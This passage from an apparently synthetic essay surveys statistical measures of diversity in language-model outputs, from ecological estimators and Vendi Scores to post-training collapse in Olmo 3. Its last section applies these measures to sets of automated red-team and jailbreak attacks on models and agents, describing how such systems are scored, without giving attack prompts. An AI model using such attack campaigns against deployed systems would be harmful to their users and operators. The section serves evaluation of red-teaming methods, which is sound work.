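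Coverage sounds impossible to know, but a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed estimates it from the sample alone. Suppose someone sets aside each output in turn and checks whether its category occurs among the rest. The check fails only for categories with a single output. If there are f1 of these, the chance that a new output belongs to an unseen category is about f1/n. Chao and Jost use a slightly more accurate version that also includes f2, the number of categories with exactly two outputs:

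coverage = 1 - (f1/n) × ((n - 1) f1 / ((n - 1) f1 + 2 f2))

On average, a sample of 100 outputs from U has 18.5 categories that appear once and 9.2 that appear twice. With these counts, the formula gives a coverage of 81.7%, which matches the true average, even though the sample is missing more than a third of the categories.

To compare several models, an evaluator would:

1. Estimate the coverage of each sample.
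2. Find the lowest coverage among them.
3. Rarefy every other sample to the size at which its expected coverage matches that value.
4. Compute the chosen index on the results.

V reaches U's coverage of 81.7% with about eight outputs, which contain 4.1 categories on average. U therefore appears 8 times as rich as V at equal coverage, compared with 6.5 times at an equal sample size of 100 outputs and a true ratio of 10.2. Comparison at equal coverage also satisfies the replication principle, while comparison at equal sample size does not.

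Chao and Jost illustrate the difference with counts of beetles from two tropical forest sites. The second-growth sample had more species than the old-growth sample, 140 against 112, but it was also larger, with 976 beetles against 237. When both samples were 237 beetles, the old-growth site had 1.60 times as many species. However, the old-growth sample had a coverage of only 65%, which the second-growth site reached with 56 beetles from about 31 species. At equal coverage, the old-growth site had 3.58 times as many species. In samples of ten beetles, both sites averaged 8.7 species.

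The ratio still depends on the coverage level (it was 2.56 at 55%), so an evaluator should report the level used. The method also discards data, although Chao and Jost find that it discards less than rarefaction to equal size. They suggest avoiding this loss by sampling each community until it reaches a target coverage, which suits language models well because generating more outputs usually costs little. In a guide for ecologists, Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) also recommend comparing Hill numbers at equal coverage rather than using equal-effort samples or traditional rarefaction.

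### Estimating the categories nobody has seen

Rarefaction compares samples but doesn't estimate how many categories a model could produce. The Chao1 estimator attempts this:

estimated richness = observed richness + ((n - 1)/n) × f1^2 / (2 f2)

The idea is that unseen categories resemble those seen once or twice. If many categories appear once and few appear twice, most of the rare categories are probably still missing. For U, the average counts from 100 outputs give 32.7 + 0.99 × 18.5 = 51, the true richness. The match is exact because all fifty rare categories are equally rare. If some are much rarer than others, the formula gives a lower bound.

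For the beetles, it gives at least 463 species at the old-growth site and 284 at the second-growth site. Their ratio is 1.6, far from the 3.58 at equal coverage, so the total richness of the two sites remains very uncertain. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues trust extrapolations of richness only up to two or three times the original sample size, but consider extrapolation much safer at orders 1 and 2.

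*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) handles this uncertainty by extending the curve of richness against sample size twice, once with the slowest growth that the data allow and once with the fastest. Each extension yields a Hill number, and the two numbers form a range. Calculating the upper number requires an estimate of the community's total size, which has no obvious equivalent for a model that can keep producing text indefinitely.

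All of these estimates rely on the number of categories with one output, and sorting errors tend to inflate that number. Chiu and Chao, in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, warn that misread DNA creates false species that occur once and inflate diversity. They replace the count of species seen once with an estimate. Diversity in a set of texts is inflated in the same way when a program fails to recognise a rewording. If five of the 100 outputs from U were rewordings of its main answer and each was put in its own category, the Chao1 estimate would rise from 51 to 67.

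### Measuring the diversity of factual claims

Wright and colleagues used equal coverage to compare the factual claims in language models' answers. The current version of their study covers 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. It uses 155 topics, including general subjects such as nuclear weapons, and people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, every model answered 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, once without and once with passages from web search results, producing 1.7 million responses in total.

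Llama 3.1 70B then split the responses into 70 million claims, three sentences at a time. A program compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones. It put two claims in the same category if a smaller model judged that each implied the other, and a claim with no match started a new category. A second algorithm split up categories with more than 100 claims. The test of mutual implication matters because embeddings can miss a contradiction. For example, the embeddings of the statements that Claude Shannon is and is not the father of information theory have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

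The team estimated the coverage of every model's claims on each topic, rarefied the samples to the lowest coverage, and computed the exponential of Shannon entropy. Comparing equal numbers of claims would have favoured repetitive models, because their samples are more complete at the same size.

Diversity generally rose from one generation of models to the next, except in the Qwen family, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 gained the most. GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic. Up to 40 web pages from a simple Google search averaged 3,110, which is 19% more. The gap is probably larger, because the web pages had much lower coverage than the models' answers and the team did not extrapolate to correct for this.

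Search results also made the models more diverse, adding about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. Larger models were less diverse. Small models averaged 219 more effective claims than medium ones, and large models averaged 186 fewer than medium ones. Both effects disappeared when the team instead measured the same responses by average embedding similarity, the metric used in the Artificial Hivemind study.

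Search results helped more for countries where the results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). The team ran the searches from the United States. For five of the eight countries tested, the models' answers matched claims from English Wikipedia more than claims from the local-language edition. No country showed a significant difference in the other direction.

The ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the scores. In a check of claims that the program had left ungrouped, about 14% belonged in an existing category. Such errors raise measured diversity and lower estimated coverage, and they could distort the comparison if they are more common for some models. The study also did not check whether claims were true, so some of the small models' diversity may come from false claims. GPT-5's score of 2,621 depends on the lowest coverage in the comparison, so it is not the number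 of claims the model could make about a topic, and adding one poorly sampled model could change every score.

### Vendi Scores that keep rising

Coverage relies on category counts, so it doesn't apply directly to the Vendi Score. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* measured the score on growing samples from three photograph collections, ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) and MS-COCO (everyday scenes). All three scores were still clearly rising at 20,000 images, about the largest sample for which the exact calculation is practical with a Gaussian kernel.

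The paper proves that, on average, the logarithm of the Vendi Score never falls as a sample grows. This logarithm is the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix that averages one term per output. Removing a random output leaves this matrix unchanged on average. The entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies, so the full set's log score is at least as high as the average log score of the sets with one output removed.

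Repeated samples of the same size give similar scores, so the error bars can be narrow even when the score is far below its value for the full distribution. With the cosine kernel, the score eventually stops growing as the sample grows, because the number of non-zero eigenvalues can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding. Fifty outputs give at most fifty non-zero eigenvalues, far below the limit for an embedding with a thousand dimensions.

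The score at order 2 again seems much less sensitive to sample size. The paper lists two Vendi Scores for ImageNet photographs, 1,748 and 2,534, presumably from samples of different sizes. The corresponding scores at order 2 are 36.4 and 36.8.

The paper also finds that image generators are less diverse than real photographs in samples of the same size. On ImageNet, six generators scored between 1,655 and 2,280, against 2,534 for the real images. The paper suggests that this happens because a training set is itself a limited sample, so a model that imitates it closely will reproduce its lower diversity. In one test, the generator StyleGAN-XL scored 2,203 after training on all of ImageNet, 1,432 after training on half, and 255 after training on a tenth.

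Those results show that the amount of training data matters, but sampling bias can't explain most of the fall. A tenth of ImageNet is still more than 100,000 photographs. If the subset was random, 20,000 images from it should score the same on average as 20,000 from the full collection. The smaller training set must have harmed the generator in some other way.

The paper's proposed correction changes the models' outputs, not the estimator. A developer can reward diversity during training, steer each new image away from earlier ones, or give more weight to unusual images afterwards. Steering with the order-2 score raised one generator's Vendi Score from 604 to 751, compared with 1,748 for real images, and also improved the measures of image quality. These methods may help developers, but an evaluator still has to deal with the effect of sample size.

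### Reporting an interval

A score from a limited sample needs an interval that shows how much it might vary. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, provide a useful example. They studied 73 promotional websites that graduate students built for different real businesses, mostly with the AI tool Lovable, in an assignment that rewarded original design. From embeddings of the homepages, they computed an order-2 Vendi Score of 12.0 and tested its stability in three ways:

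| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove one site at a time | 11.7 to 12.4 |
| Jackknife, 95% interval | 9.1 to 15.0 |
| Random subsets of 66 sites | 11.0 to 12.8 |

The first row shows that no single site determines the score, but it isn't a confidence interval. Each set leaves out one site, so any two sets share almost all their sites and their scores barely differ. The jackknife uses the same 73 scores and scales up their spread to estimate how much the result would vary between new samples of 73 sites.

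The subsets of 66 have a similar problem, because each contains 90% of the original sites. A rough correction is to multiply the interval's width by the square root of 66/7, or about 3.1. This gives a width of 5.5, close to the jackknife's 5.9, so the wider interval is better to quote.

Boussioux and colleagues rejected the ordinary bootstrap, which draws 73 sites at random with replacement and repeats this many times. Each draw contains only about 46 different sites on average, and the rest are exact copies. The copies make the set look more repetitive than a real sample of 73 new sites would be. By the formula for order 2, the bootstrap scores would centre on about

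1 / (1/73 + (72/73) × (1/12.0)) = 10.4

instead of 12.0. The bootstrap works better when the repeated unit is a whole topic or prompt. Wright and colleagues resampled the scores of their 155 topics, which can repeat a topic's score without duplicating any claims within it.

None of the three methods removes the bias in the original score. Simpson's formula leaves out each site's similarity to itself. If the 73 sites are a random sample of what such students would build, doing the same here raises the estimate from 12.0 to about 14.2. The higher estimate is inside the jackknife interval but outside the two narrower ranges.

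The interval also accounts only for the choice of sites. When the team cropped the screenshots to the top 1,440 pixels, the score rose to 16.3, and when they used only the first screen of each page, it rose to 24.2. Both scores are outside the jackknife interval, so which part of a page was compared mattered more than which sites were sampled. An evaluator should report how the score changes under other reasonable choices of this kind, since collecting more outputs won't reduce the uncertainty they create.

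## Do the indices detect known differences in diversity?

Researchers have tested diversity indices in two ways. They have built sets of items with a known order of diversity and checked whether an index ranks them correctly. They have also applied several indices to a model's outputs before and after training that is widely thought to make those outputs more alike. The indices disagree more on real text than on simulated data.

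### The EmbDivBench benchmark

Su and colleagues built EmbDivBench to test 21 measures that work on embeddings. They sort the measures into four families:

- **Distance-based** measures summarise the distances between pairs of items. Besides mean pairwise distance, they include Chamfer Distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour.
- **Geometry-based** measures treat the embeddings as a cloud of points and measure its spread. Cluster Inertia, for example, sorts the points into clusters and adds up their squared distances from the cluster centres.
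- **Distribution-based** measures, such as the Vendi Score, mostly compute an effective number or an entropy.
- **Graph-based** measures treat the items as a network. MST Dispersion is the total length of the shortest set of links that connects every item.

Every test set has 10,000 items, sorted into categories that belong to broader groups. Each test compares five sets that differ in only one of variety, balance or disparity.

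| Test | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories | 10 groups, equal shares |
| Balance | five distributions, from equal to strongly skewed | 50 categories, 10 groups |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 groups | 50 categories, equal shares |

In the disparity test, 10 groups give each category four close relatives, and 50 groups give it none.

The steps in the balance test are uneven. The table below gives each distribution's Hill number of order 2, assuming categories described together have equal shares and the Zipfian shares are proportional to 1/rank.

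| Distribution over 50 categories | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 |
| Top 10 categories hold 40% | 40 |
| Top 10 categories hold 60% | 25 |
| Zipfian | 12 |
| Largest holds 50%, next four hold 30% | 3.7 |

Even the most skewed set is much more diverse than the collapsed set, which scores 1.21.

The benchmark has two versions. In the simulated version, the items are random points in 384 dimensions, clustered by category and group. In the text version, the items are sentences from English Wikipedia, with topics as categories and broader subject areas as groups. A small embedding model, MiniLM, converts the sentences into vectors.

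A measure's score is the rank correlation between its values and the true order of the five sets, averaged over five random versions of each test. A perfect order scores 1, and swapping two neighbouring sets lowers the score to 0.9.

On the simulated data, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three tests, with little variation between versions. They were mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score, Rényi kernel entropy, Graph Entropy, the log-determinant of the similarity matrix, and DCScore, which estimates how well a classifier could tell each item from the rest. No measure met this standard on Wikipedia text. Graph Entropy had the highest average over the three tests there, at 0.88. The best measures in the other three families were Cluster Inertia (0.85), Chamfer Distance (0.82) and the Vendi Score of order 1 (0.77). The log-determinant's score on the disparity test fell from 1.00 on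 the simulated data to 0.24 on Wikipedia text.

Mean pairwise distance dropped to about half its simulated average, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The design of the variety test suggests one reason. As the number of categories rises from 10 to 50, the share of pairs from the same category falls from 10% to 2%. This affects only 8% of pairs, and their members still belong to the same broad group, so the average moves very little. The choice of topics could easily affect it more.

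Chamfer Distance did well here even though it violates two of the three axioms for distances, one more than mean pairwise distance. An index can violate an axiom in unusual cases and still rank ordinary sets well.

No measure responded strongly to one property and barely to the other two. A fall in any of these scores therefore doesn't show whether a model's outputs cover fewer categories, are concentrated in a few of them, or differ less between categories.

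### How Graph Entropy works

Graph Entropy starts with the distances from one item to all the others and divides each by their total:

f_ij = d_ij / (sum over k of d_ik)

These fractions sum to 1, so they have a Shannon entropy:

I_i = -(sum over j of f_ij ln f_ij)

The index is the sum of I_i over all items. It is highest when every item is equally far from every other. Because the sum grows with the number of items, the average per item is easier to interpret.

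Suppose outputs in the same category are identical and outputs in different categories are at distance 1. In the even set, each output has 90 others at distance 1, so its entropy is ln 90 = 4.50. In the collapsed set, each of the 91 common outputs has only nine others at distance 1, so its entropy is ln 9 = 2.20. The nine rare outputs each have an entropy of ln 99 = 4.60, so the collapsed set averages 2.41, clearly below the even set's 4.50.

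This formula depends only on relative distances. If the ten categories are kinds of flowing water, at distance 0.2 from each other, the even set still scores 4.50. This protects Graph Entropy from the background similarity that lowers the Vendi Score of unrelated texts. For the same reason, the index wouldn't detect a collapse that shrank all the distances between a model's answers by the same proportion. EmbDivBench doesn't test for this, because adding groups changes some distances more than others.

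Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a difference. With the same idealised distances, going from 10 to 50 equal categories in a set of 10,000 raises the average from ln 9,000 = 9.10 to ln 9,800 = 9.19, an increase of less than 1%. This increase is enough for a perfect score on the benchmark, but a developer might not notice it on a chart.

Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy when no single property matters most, with the Vendi Score as second choice. On these large sets, the Vendi Score also took only about 3% as long to compute as mean pairwise distance. They prefer MST Dispersion for measuring disparity, because Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM embeddings to 0.50 with Qwen3 embeddings.

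### Limits of the benchmark

One of the researchers checked 750 of the Wikipedia sentences and found that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic. For example, a sentence about where Gerhard Fisher studied electronics appeared under "Prisons", apparently because he invented a metal detector that prisons use. Su and colleagues expect these errors to affect all five sets in a test about equally. But their check can't rule out moderate differences, because it covered only 50 sentences per level and the error rate in the variety test ranged from 12% to 28%.

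The results also depend on the embedding. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonable on both with Qwen3, and strong on balance but not on variety with a third model, E5. An embedding model trained to recognise writing style couldn't detect differences in topic. Most measures did better with Qwen3, but the researchers had used Qwen3 to pick topics whose names were far apart, which may have given it an advantage.

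The main limitation for studying mode collapse is that the test uses 10,000 encyclopedia sentences on up to 50 topics, not 50 answers to one prompt. Answers to one prompt share a topic, so their embeddings are closer together. A measure that can distinguish sentences about anthropology from sentences about materials science may not distinguish answers that use different metaphors for time.

### Tracking diversity through post-training

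*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tests several indices on answers to the same prompt. It compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released the model from each training stage. Two lineages, Think and Instruct, went through three stages after the base model: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks.

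The table shows the average change in mean pairwise distance between embeddings at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Lineage | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | -7 | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. The study concludes that the training data help determine when diversity is lost. However, the comparison is confounded because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its smaller loss at that stage is a partial recovery of the diversity Think had lost.

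The study also measured vocabulary. Its score is the number of different sequences of one to five tokens (words or parts of words) in a set of answers, divided by the number expected if the tokens were drawn at random. The next table compares the base model with the final Think model on five tasks.

| Task | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Vocabulary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 → 0.199 | 6.9 → 2.6 | 0.23 → 0.80 |
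| Questions about values | 0.408 → 0.091 | 4.6 → 1.6 | 0.24 → 0.74 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 → 0.092 | 5.2 → 1.6 | 0.67 → 0.59 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.051 | 2.1 → 1.3 | 0.45 → 0.32 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.117 | 2.5 → 1.7 | 0.57 → 0.46 |

Both embedding scores fell on all 15 tasks. The vocabulary score rose on ten and fell on five, with the largest rises in open-ended writing. The study's explanation is that trained models express the same content in varied words. But repetition within a single answer also lowers the vocabulary score, so if the base model often repeated its own phrases, part of the rise would come from less repetition within answers rather than greater differences between them.

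A third kind of score uses a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. This score barely changed for stories (1.16 to 1.12) but fell clearly for school mathematics (1.08 to 0.70). Stories can have very similar embeddings even when their details conflict.

### How much of the loss is bad outputs?

Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes, so the study recalculated mean pairwise distance using only correct answers, as with quality-gated counts. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model.

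| Task | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 |
| School mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 |

On IFEval, nearly all of the fall in diversity remains when the wrong answers are removed. The study attributes 83% of the fall to real narrowing, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. For MBPP, another programming test, the study reports 38%, but its published scores imply 62% to 65%, so the text may have swapped the share due to narrowing with the remainder.

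The HumanEval result is weaker evidence than it looks. Diversity among correct answers can only be measured when there are at least two, and the base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Its score of 0.123 therefore comes from at most 23 of the 164 problems, presumably the easiest.

Bad outputs can also make diversity seem to recover. When the researchers stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, diversity stayed low on most tasks. But in the study's own scores, mean pairwise distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, although the study reports no recovery on any task. The share of these summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the new variety probably came from poor writing.

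The diversity of correct answers seems to have practical consequences. Two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt, but one had twice the mean pairwise distance among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7.

### Grammar and vocabulary in two generations of models

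In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared news writing by counting grammatical categories instead of using embeddings. They gave models the headlines and first three words of *New York Times* articles and asked for the opening paragraph. Six of the models were base models from 2023, and six were newer models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4o. The researchers then used a computer grammar of English to label every sentence's constructions and "lexical types", detailed word classes such as verbs that take a particular kind of clause.

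The team computed Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index from the shares of these categories. Human articles had the most diverse constructions, followed by those of the older models and then the newer ones. The older models had more diverse lexical types than the human writers, and the newer models had the least diverse.

The two indices agree in the comparisons the paper describes for both. Both show only a slight change in the diversity of constructions in human articles between 2023 and 2025, and much less varied punctuation in the newer models. Gude and colleagues don't test agreement systematically, and entropy and Gini-Simpson can rank skewed sets differently, as they did for U and V. Here the choice of index seems to matter less than the choice between constructions and lexical types, which changes whether people or older models rank first.

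The comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction training because the newer models also had a different prompt, which asked for a paragraph of several sentences. They also wrote longer sentences (about 26 to 30 tokens, against 18 to 19 for the older models). Only 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with about a third of human sentences. Some of the older models' lexical variety came from words like "I", "you" and "we", which are common in quotations, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone.

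The study also measures a different kind of diversity from the Olmo 3 study. Each model wrote one paragraph per headline, so the indices describe the range of grammar across thousands of articles. A model could vary its grammar across headlines and still write nearly the same paragraph each time it gets the same headline.

### Measuring surprise instead of distance

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) proposes a measure that needs neither embeddings nor categories. A base language model reads a set of responses one after another. If the responses are alike, the earlier ones help it predict the later ones, so its prediction error falls, whereas the error stays high if they have little in common.

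For the k-th response, the surprise per byte of text is

a_k = -log2(probability of response k, given the prompt and earlier responses) / (length of response k in bytes)

The team averages this over many random orders of the responses and uses the final value, a_n. Random characters would also stay surprising, so they multiply by a coherence term:

C = 2^(-average surprise per byte of each response read alone)

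score = C × a_n

If each response has a surprise of 1.25 bits per byte when read alone, C is 0.42. The score is then 0.42 if the last response has a surprise of 1 bit per byte when read after the others, and 0.04 if that surprise falls to 0.1 bits per byte.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the measure on McDiv, a benchmark of responses written by crowd workers. In its "nuggets" subset, a worker writes five different continuations of a text for a high-diversity set, then paraphrases one of them five times for a low-diversity set. The first two columns below show how accurately each measure separates high from low diversity, where 0.5 is chance. The last column uses responses written by a model and shows each measure's rank correlation with the model's temperature. All three columns use the tasks in which the writer continues a prompt.

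| Measure | Full McDiv | Nuggets | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C × a_n | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.847 |
| a_n alone | 0.781 | 0.705 | 0.932 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.897 | 0.850 | 0.747 |
| Distinct word sequences | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.917 |

Sentence embeddings are the best measure for recognising different content and the worst for detecting differences in temperature. Counting distinct word sequences works well for temperature but does no better than chance on the nuggets. Which measure looks best therefore depends on which known difference is tested. Khoriaty and colleagues give the temperature test little weight because a higher temperature directly makes text less predictable without necessarily adding ideas.

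The new measure was less accurate than sentence embeddings on all nine tests with high- and low-diversity labels, and a larger base model didn't close the gap. The team chose the formula after seeing its results on this benchmark, so those figures may overstate its accuracy.

They then applied the formula, without further changes, to OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series as Olmo 3. On 150 general prompts with ten responses each, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. The stages ranked in the same order on 39 prompts from NoveltyBench.

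A vocabulary score and an embedding score also showed this decline, unlike in the Olmo 3 study, where the vocabulary score often rose. The OLMo-2 responses were short, sampled at a higher temperature, and cut to equal lengths for each prompt. Any of these differences, or the change of model, could explain why the results conflict, but post-training doesn't always raise the vocabulary score.

The measure has its own weakness because it depends on how predictable each text is as well as on what the texts share. Suppose two sets each contain unrelated texts, so that earlier responses never help predict later ones. A set whose texts have a surprise of 0.65 bits per byte scores 0.41, while one whose texts have 1.44 bits per byte scores 0.53. A plain writing style can therefore look like a lack of diversity. In another test, with Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, scrambled responses based on a few templates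 scored 0.29 and coherent responses of a few kinds scored 0.19, the opposite of what the team intended.

### Disagreements from the index and from the features

An evaluator can tell whether a disagreement comes from the index or the embeddings by changing only one of them. In the Olmo 3 study, mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score use the same embeddings, so any disagreement between them comes from the index. Both show that post-training reduced diversity on every task, but they rank the tasks differently by diversity. The base model's Python functions have a higher mean distance than its summaries of Reddit posts (0.411 against 0.353) but a much lower Vendi Score (2.5 against 4.2).

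Mean distance and the Vendi Score can rank two sets of answers in opposite orders. If 16 answers form two equal groups, with identical answers inside each group and a similarity of 0 between the groups, the mean distance is 0.53 and the Vendi Score is 2. If the 16 answers are instead all at distance 0.35 from each other, the mean distance falls to 0.35 but the Vendi Score rises to 4.6. Mean distance is higher for the few answers that are far apart, while the Vendi Score is higher for the many that differ moderately. This disagreement comes from the formulas, so better embeddings wouldn't remove it.

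The same study measured the mean pairwise distance between correct programs in two ways, once with embeddings designed for code and once by comparing the programs' syntactic structure. When DPO followed fine-tuning in the Instruct lineage, the embedding distance on HumanEval fell from 0.167 to 0.113, while the structural distance rose from 0.591 to 0.674. MBPP showed the same pattern. The two measures differ only in the features they compare, so the opposite results come from the choice of features. The reversal between constructions and lexical types in news writing has the same cause.

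It is harder to tell why the vocabulary score conflicts with the embedding scores, which measure meaning, because they differ in both features and formula. The features are probably the main cause, since the conflict remains when the Vendi Score replaces mean distance, but text length and repetition within answers may also contribute.

An evaluator should therefore choose the features before the index. If an embedding can't distinguish two ideas, no formula will recover the difference. An evaluator can check this for a particular prompt with a small version of the McDiv test, comparing several paraphrases of one answer with the same number of different answers. If the features don't separate the two sets, scores based on them will be weak evidence about mode collapse in a model's outputs.

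## What counts as a narrower set of red-team attacks?

Red-teamers want variety to find different failures, and one success of a new kind may matter more than another hundred on a known weakness. Indices based on shares can barely change when a new kind of success appears. If an attacker succeeds 500 times in one way and once in another, the effective number of order 1 is only 1.01.

An attack set can lose variety in its wording, its strategies or the failures it finds. Researchers have used different indices for each, and the results don't always agree.

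### Counting failures

The 2026 paper *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes measuring union coverage, the share of test items on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. If two variants each succeed on 40 of 100 items, their union coverage is 40% when the items are the same and 80% when none overlap, but their average success rate is 40% either way. Union coverage doesn't identify why attacks succeed, so one underlying weakness could still explain all 80 successes.

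*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting causes. Its system tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools, and labels each confirmed weakness by its consequence, method and the environment where it occurred. Each distinct combination counts as one unique vulnerability. One version succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while another succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. A developer who compared only success rates would have chosen the version that found far fewer vulnerabilities.

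These counts are a form of richness, so they depend on how many attacks the testers collect. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) uses 9 risk categories and 12 strategies, which make 108 possible combinations. The first 500 successful attacks covered every category and strategy, but in one of the two groups tested they included only a little over 65 combinations. The count kept rising as the system generated more attacks.

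Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rarefaction in *CoFiBreak* to control for sample size. They put each attacker's successes in random order 80 times and compared the average number of distinct strategies after the same number of successes. Against three commercial models, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as the strongest baseline, counted from a list of 397 fine-grained labels. However, each turn of an attack can receive several labels, so attacks that combine more strategies raise the count even at an equal number of successes.

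None of these counts measures how serious a failure is. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore reports severity separately from the number of unique vulnerabilities and the number of threat categories covered.

### Word overlap and embedding distance

Many red-teaming studies measure the attack texts instead, which is easier than identifying separate failures. The usual score is Self-BLEU, which measures how many of each text's word sequences also occur in the other texts in the set. A lower score means less overlap. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) used a version that compares only single words, and a 2026 paper on the same system kept it as the main diversity score to match earlier work.

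A low Self-BLEU score can't rule out that a set consists of rewordings of one attack. *VERA-V* (2025) takes a Self-BLEU of about 0.44 as confirmation that its attacks have not collapsed, but the number means little without a comparison. *AgentPhishing* (2026) is more careful, with a rule set in advance to flag any set whose Self-BLEU reached 1.3 times that of a baseline set. None of the seven sets reached this limit of 0.3171, though the strongest attack came close at 0.3108. The paper also warns against comparing sets of different sizes, because a larger set gives each text more references to match, which tends to raise Self-BLEU even if the attacks are no more alike.

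Embedding distance has a different problem, because it mostly reflects what an attack is trying to achieve. Song and colleagues compared pairs of attacks that shared a goal, a strategy or both. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average similarities were:

| What the pair shares | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Goal and strategy | 0.717 |
| Goal only | 0.649 |
| Strategy only | 0.347 |

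Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.068, while changing the goal lowered it by 0.370. Another embedding model and another list of strategies gave the same pattern.

An evaluator who pools attacks on many goals mainly measures the variety of the goals, which the testers chose themselves. One attacker's attacks had an average pairwise distance of 0.305 on a standard benchmark. When Song and colleagues removed the information about the goal from the embeddings, the distance fell to 0.004, so the attacks differed in little besides their goals.

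In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) similarly object to both kinds of score, arguing that varied words or embeddings don't necessarily mean varied attack styles or risk categories. They measure how much of a grid of styles and categories the attacks cover.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers that differed only in a setting meant to make the outputs less predictable. With the setting on, Self-BLEU improved from 0.42 to 0.30 and embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34, but when the researchers read the attacks, they saw no meaningful gain in variety. They relied on judgement rather than a count. They agreed that the framing of the attacks varied more but considered the differences superficial, and someone with finer categories might have disagreed.

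### Can two indices prevent false readings?

The remaining approach is to label the attacks by category and compute an ecological index from the categories' shares. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) did this with attack success rates in 11 risk categories. Normalised entropy rose from 0.89 with an earlier method to 0.95 with the paper's own, and the Gini-Simpson index rose from 0.87 to 0.90. The effective number of categories (order 2), calculated from the published success rates, rose from 8.1 to 9.6.

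These figures measure how evenly the attacks succeeded across categories. An attacker with a 1% success rate in every category would score higher than either method. Both methods also failed completely in one of the 11 categories. That barely affects normalised entropy, which can still reach ln 10 / ln 11 = 0.96 with one category empty.

He and colleagues also report normalised entropy and the Gini-Simpson index, and argue that using both prevents false readings. A few lucky hits in rare categories might raise the entropy but would hardly change Gini-Simpson. A set spread evenly over only a few of the valid categories might score well on Gini-Simpson, but its normalised entropy would be low. Their most balanced attacker scored 0.903 on entropy and 0.736 on Gini-Simpson for the consequences of the weaknesses it found. They say that another attacker, which scored 0.593 and 0.475, showed mode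 collapse.

The argument about entropy holds only if the divisor includes valid categories that no attack reached. He et al. define the divisor this way, but they call the result Pielou evenness, which normally excludes empty categories.

Set U, which has half its items in one category and 1% in each of fifty others, is a harder test. It scores 0.67 on normalised entropy and 0.75 on Gini-Simpson. The Gini-Simpson value is higher than any in the ASPIRE results, and the entropy is clearly above that of the attacker He and colleagues considered collapsed. U therefore looks reasonably diverse on both indices, even though half of it is a single kind of attack.

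A set of attacks spread evenly over four categories from a list of eight gets the same two scores, with a normalised entropy of ln 4 / ln 8 = 0.67 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.75. This set misses half the list, whereas the earlier set covers 51 kinds of failure but relies heavily on one of them. The number of categories and the largest share would distinguish the two sets (4 and 25%, against 51 and 50%).

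Normalised entropy and Gini-Simpson also change little when rare categories disappear. If U loses 25 of its 50 rare categories and the other 25 double in size, normalised entropy falls only from 0.67 to 0.59 and Gini-Simpson falls by less than 0.01, although He et al. write that entropy heavily penalises such omissions. Both indices do detect severe concentration, since the collapsed set scores only 0.22 and 0.17.

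Readers also need to know which list of categories the scores use. He et al. report 43 distinct consequences for their strongest attacker. With 43 categories, a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736 would mean a normalised entropy of at most about 0.67, far below the reported 0.903. The scores must therefore come from a shorter list of broader types, or from averages over several test environments.

### A study of three attackers in training

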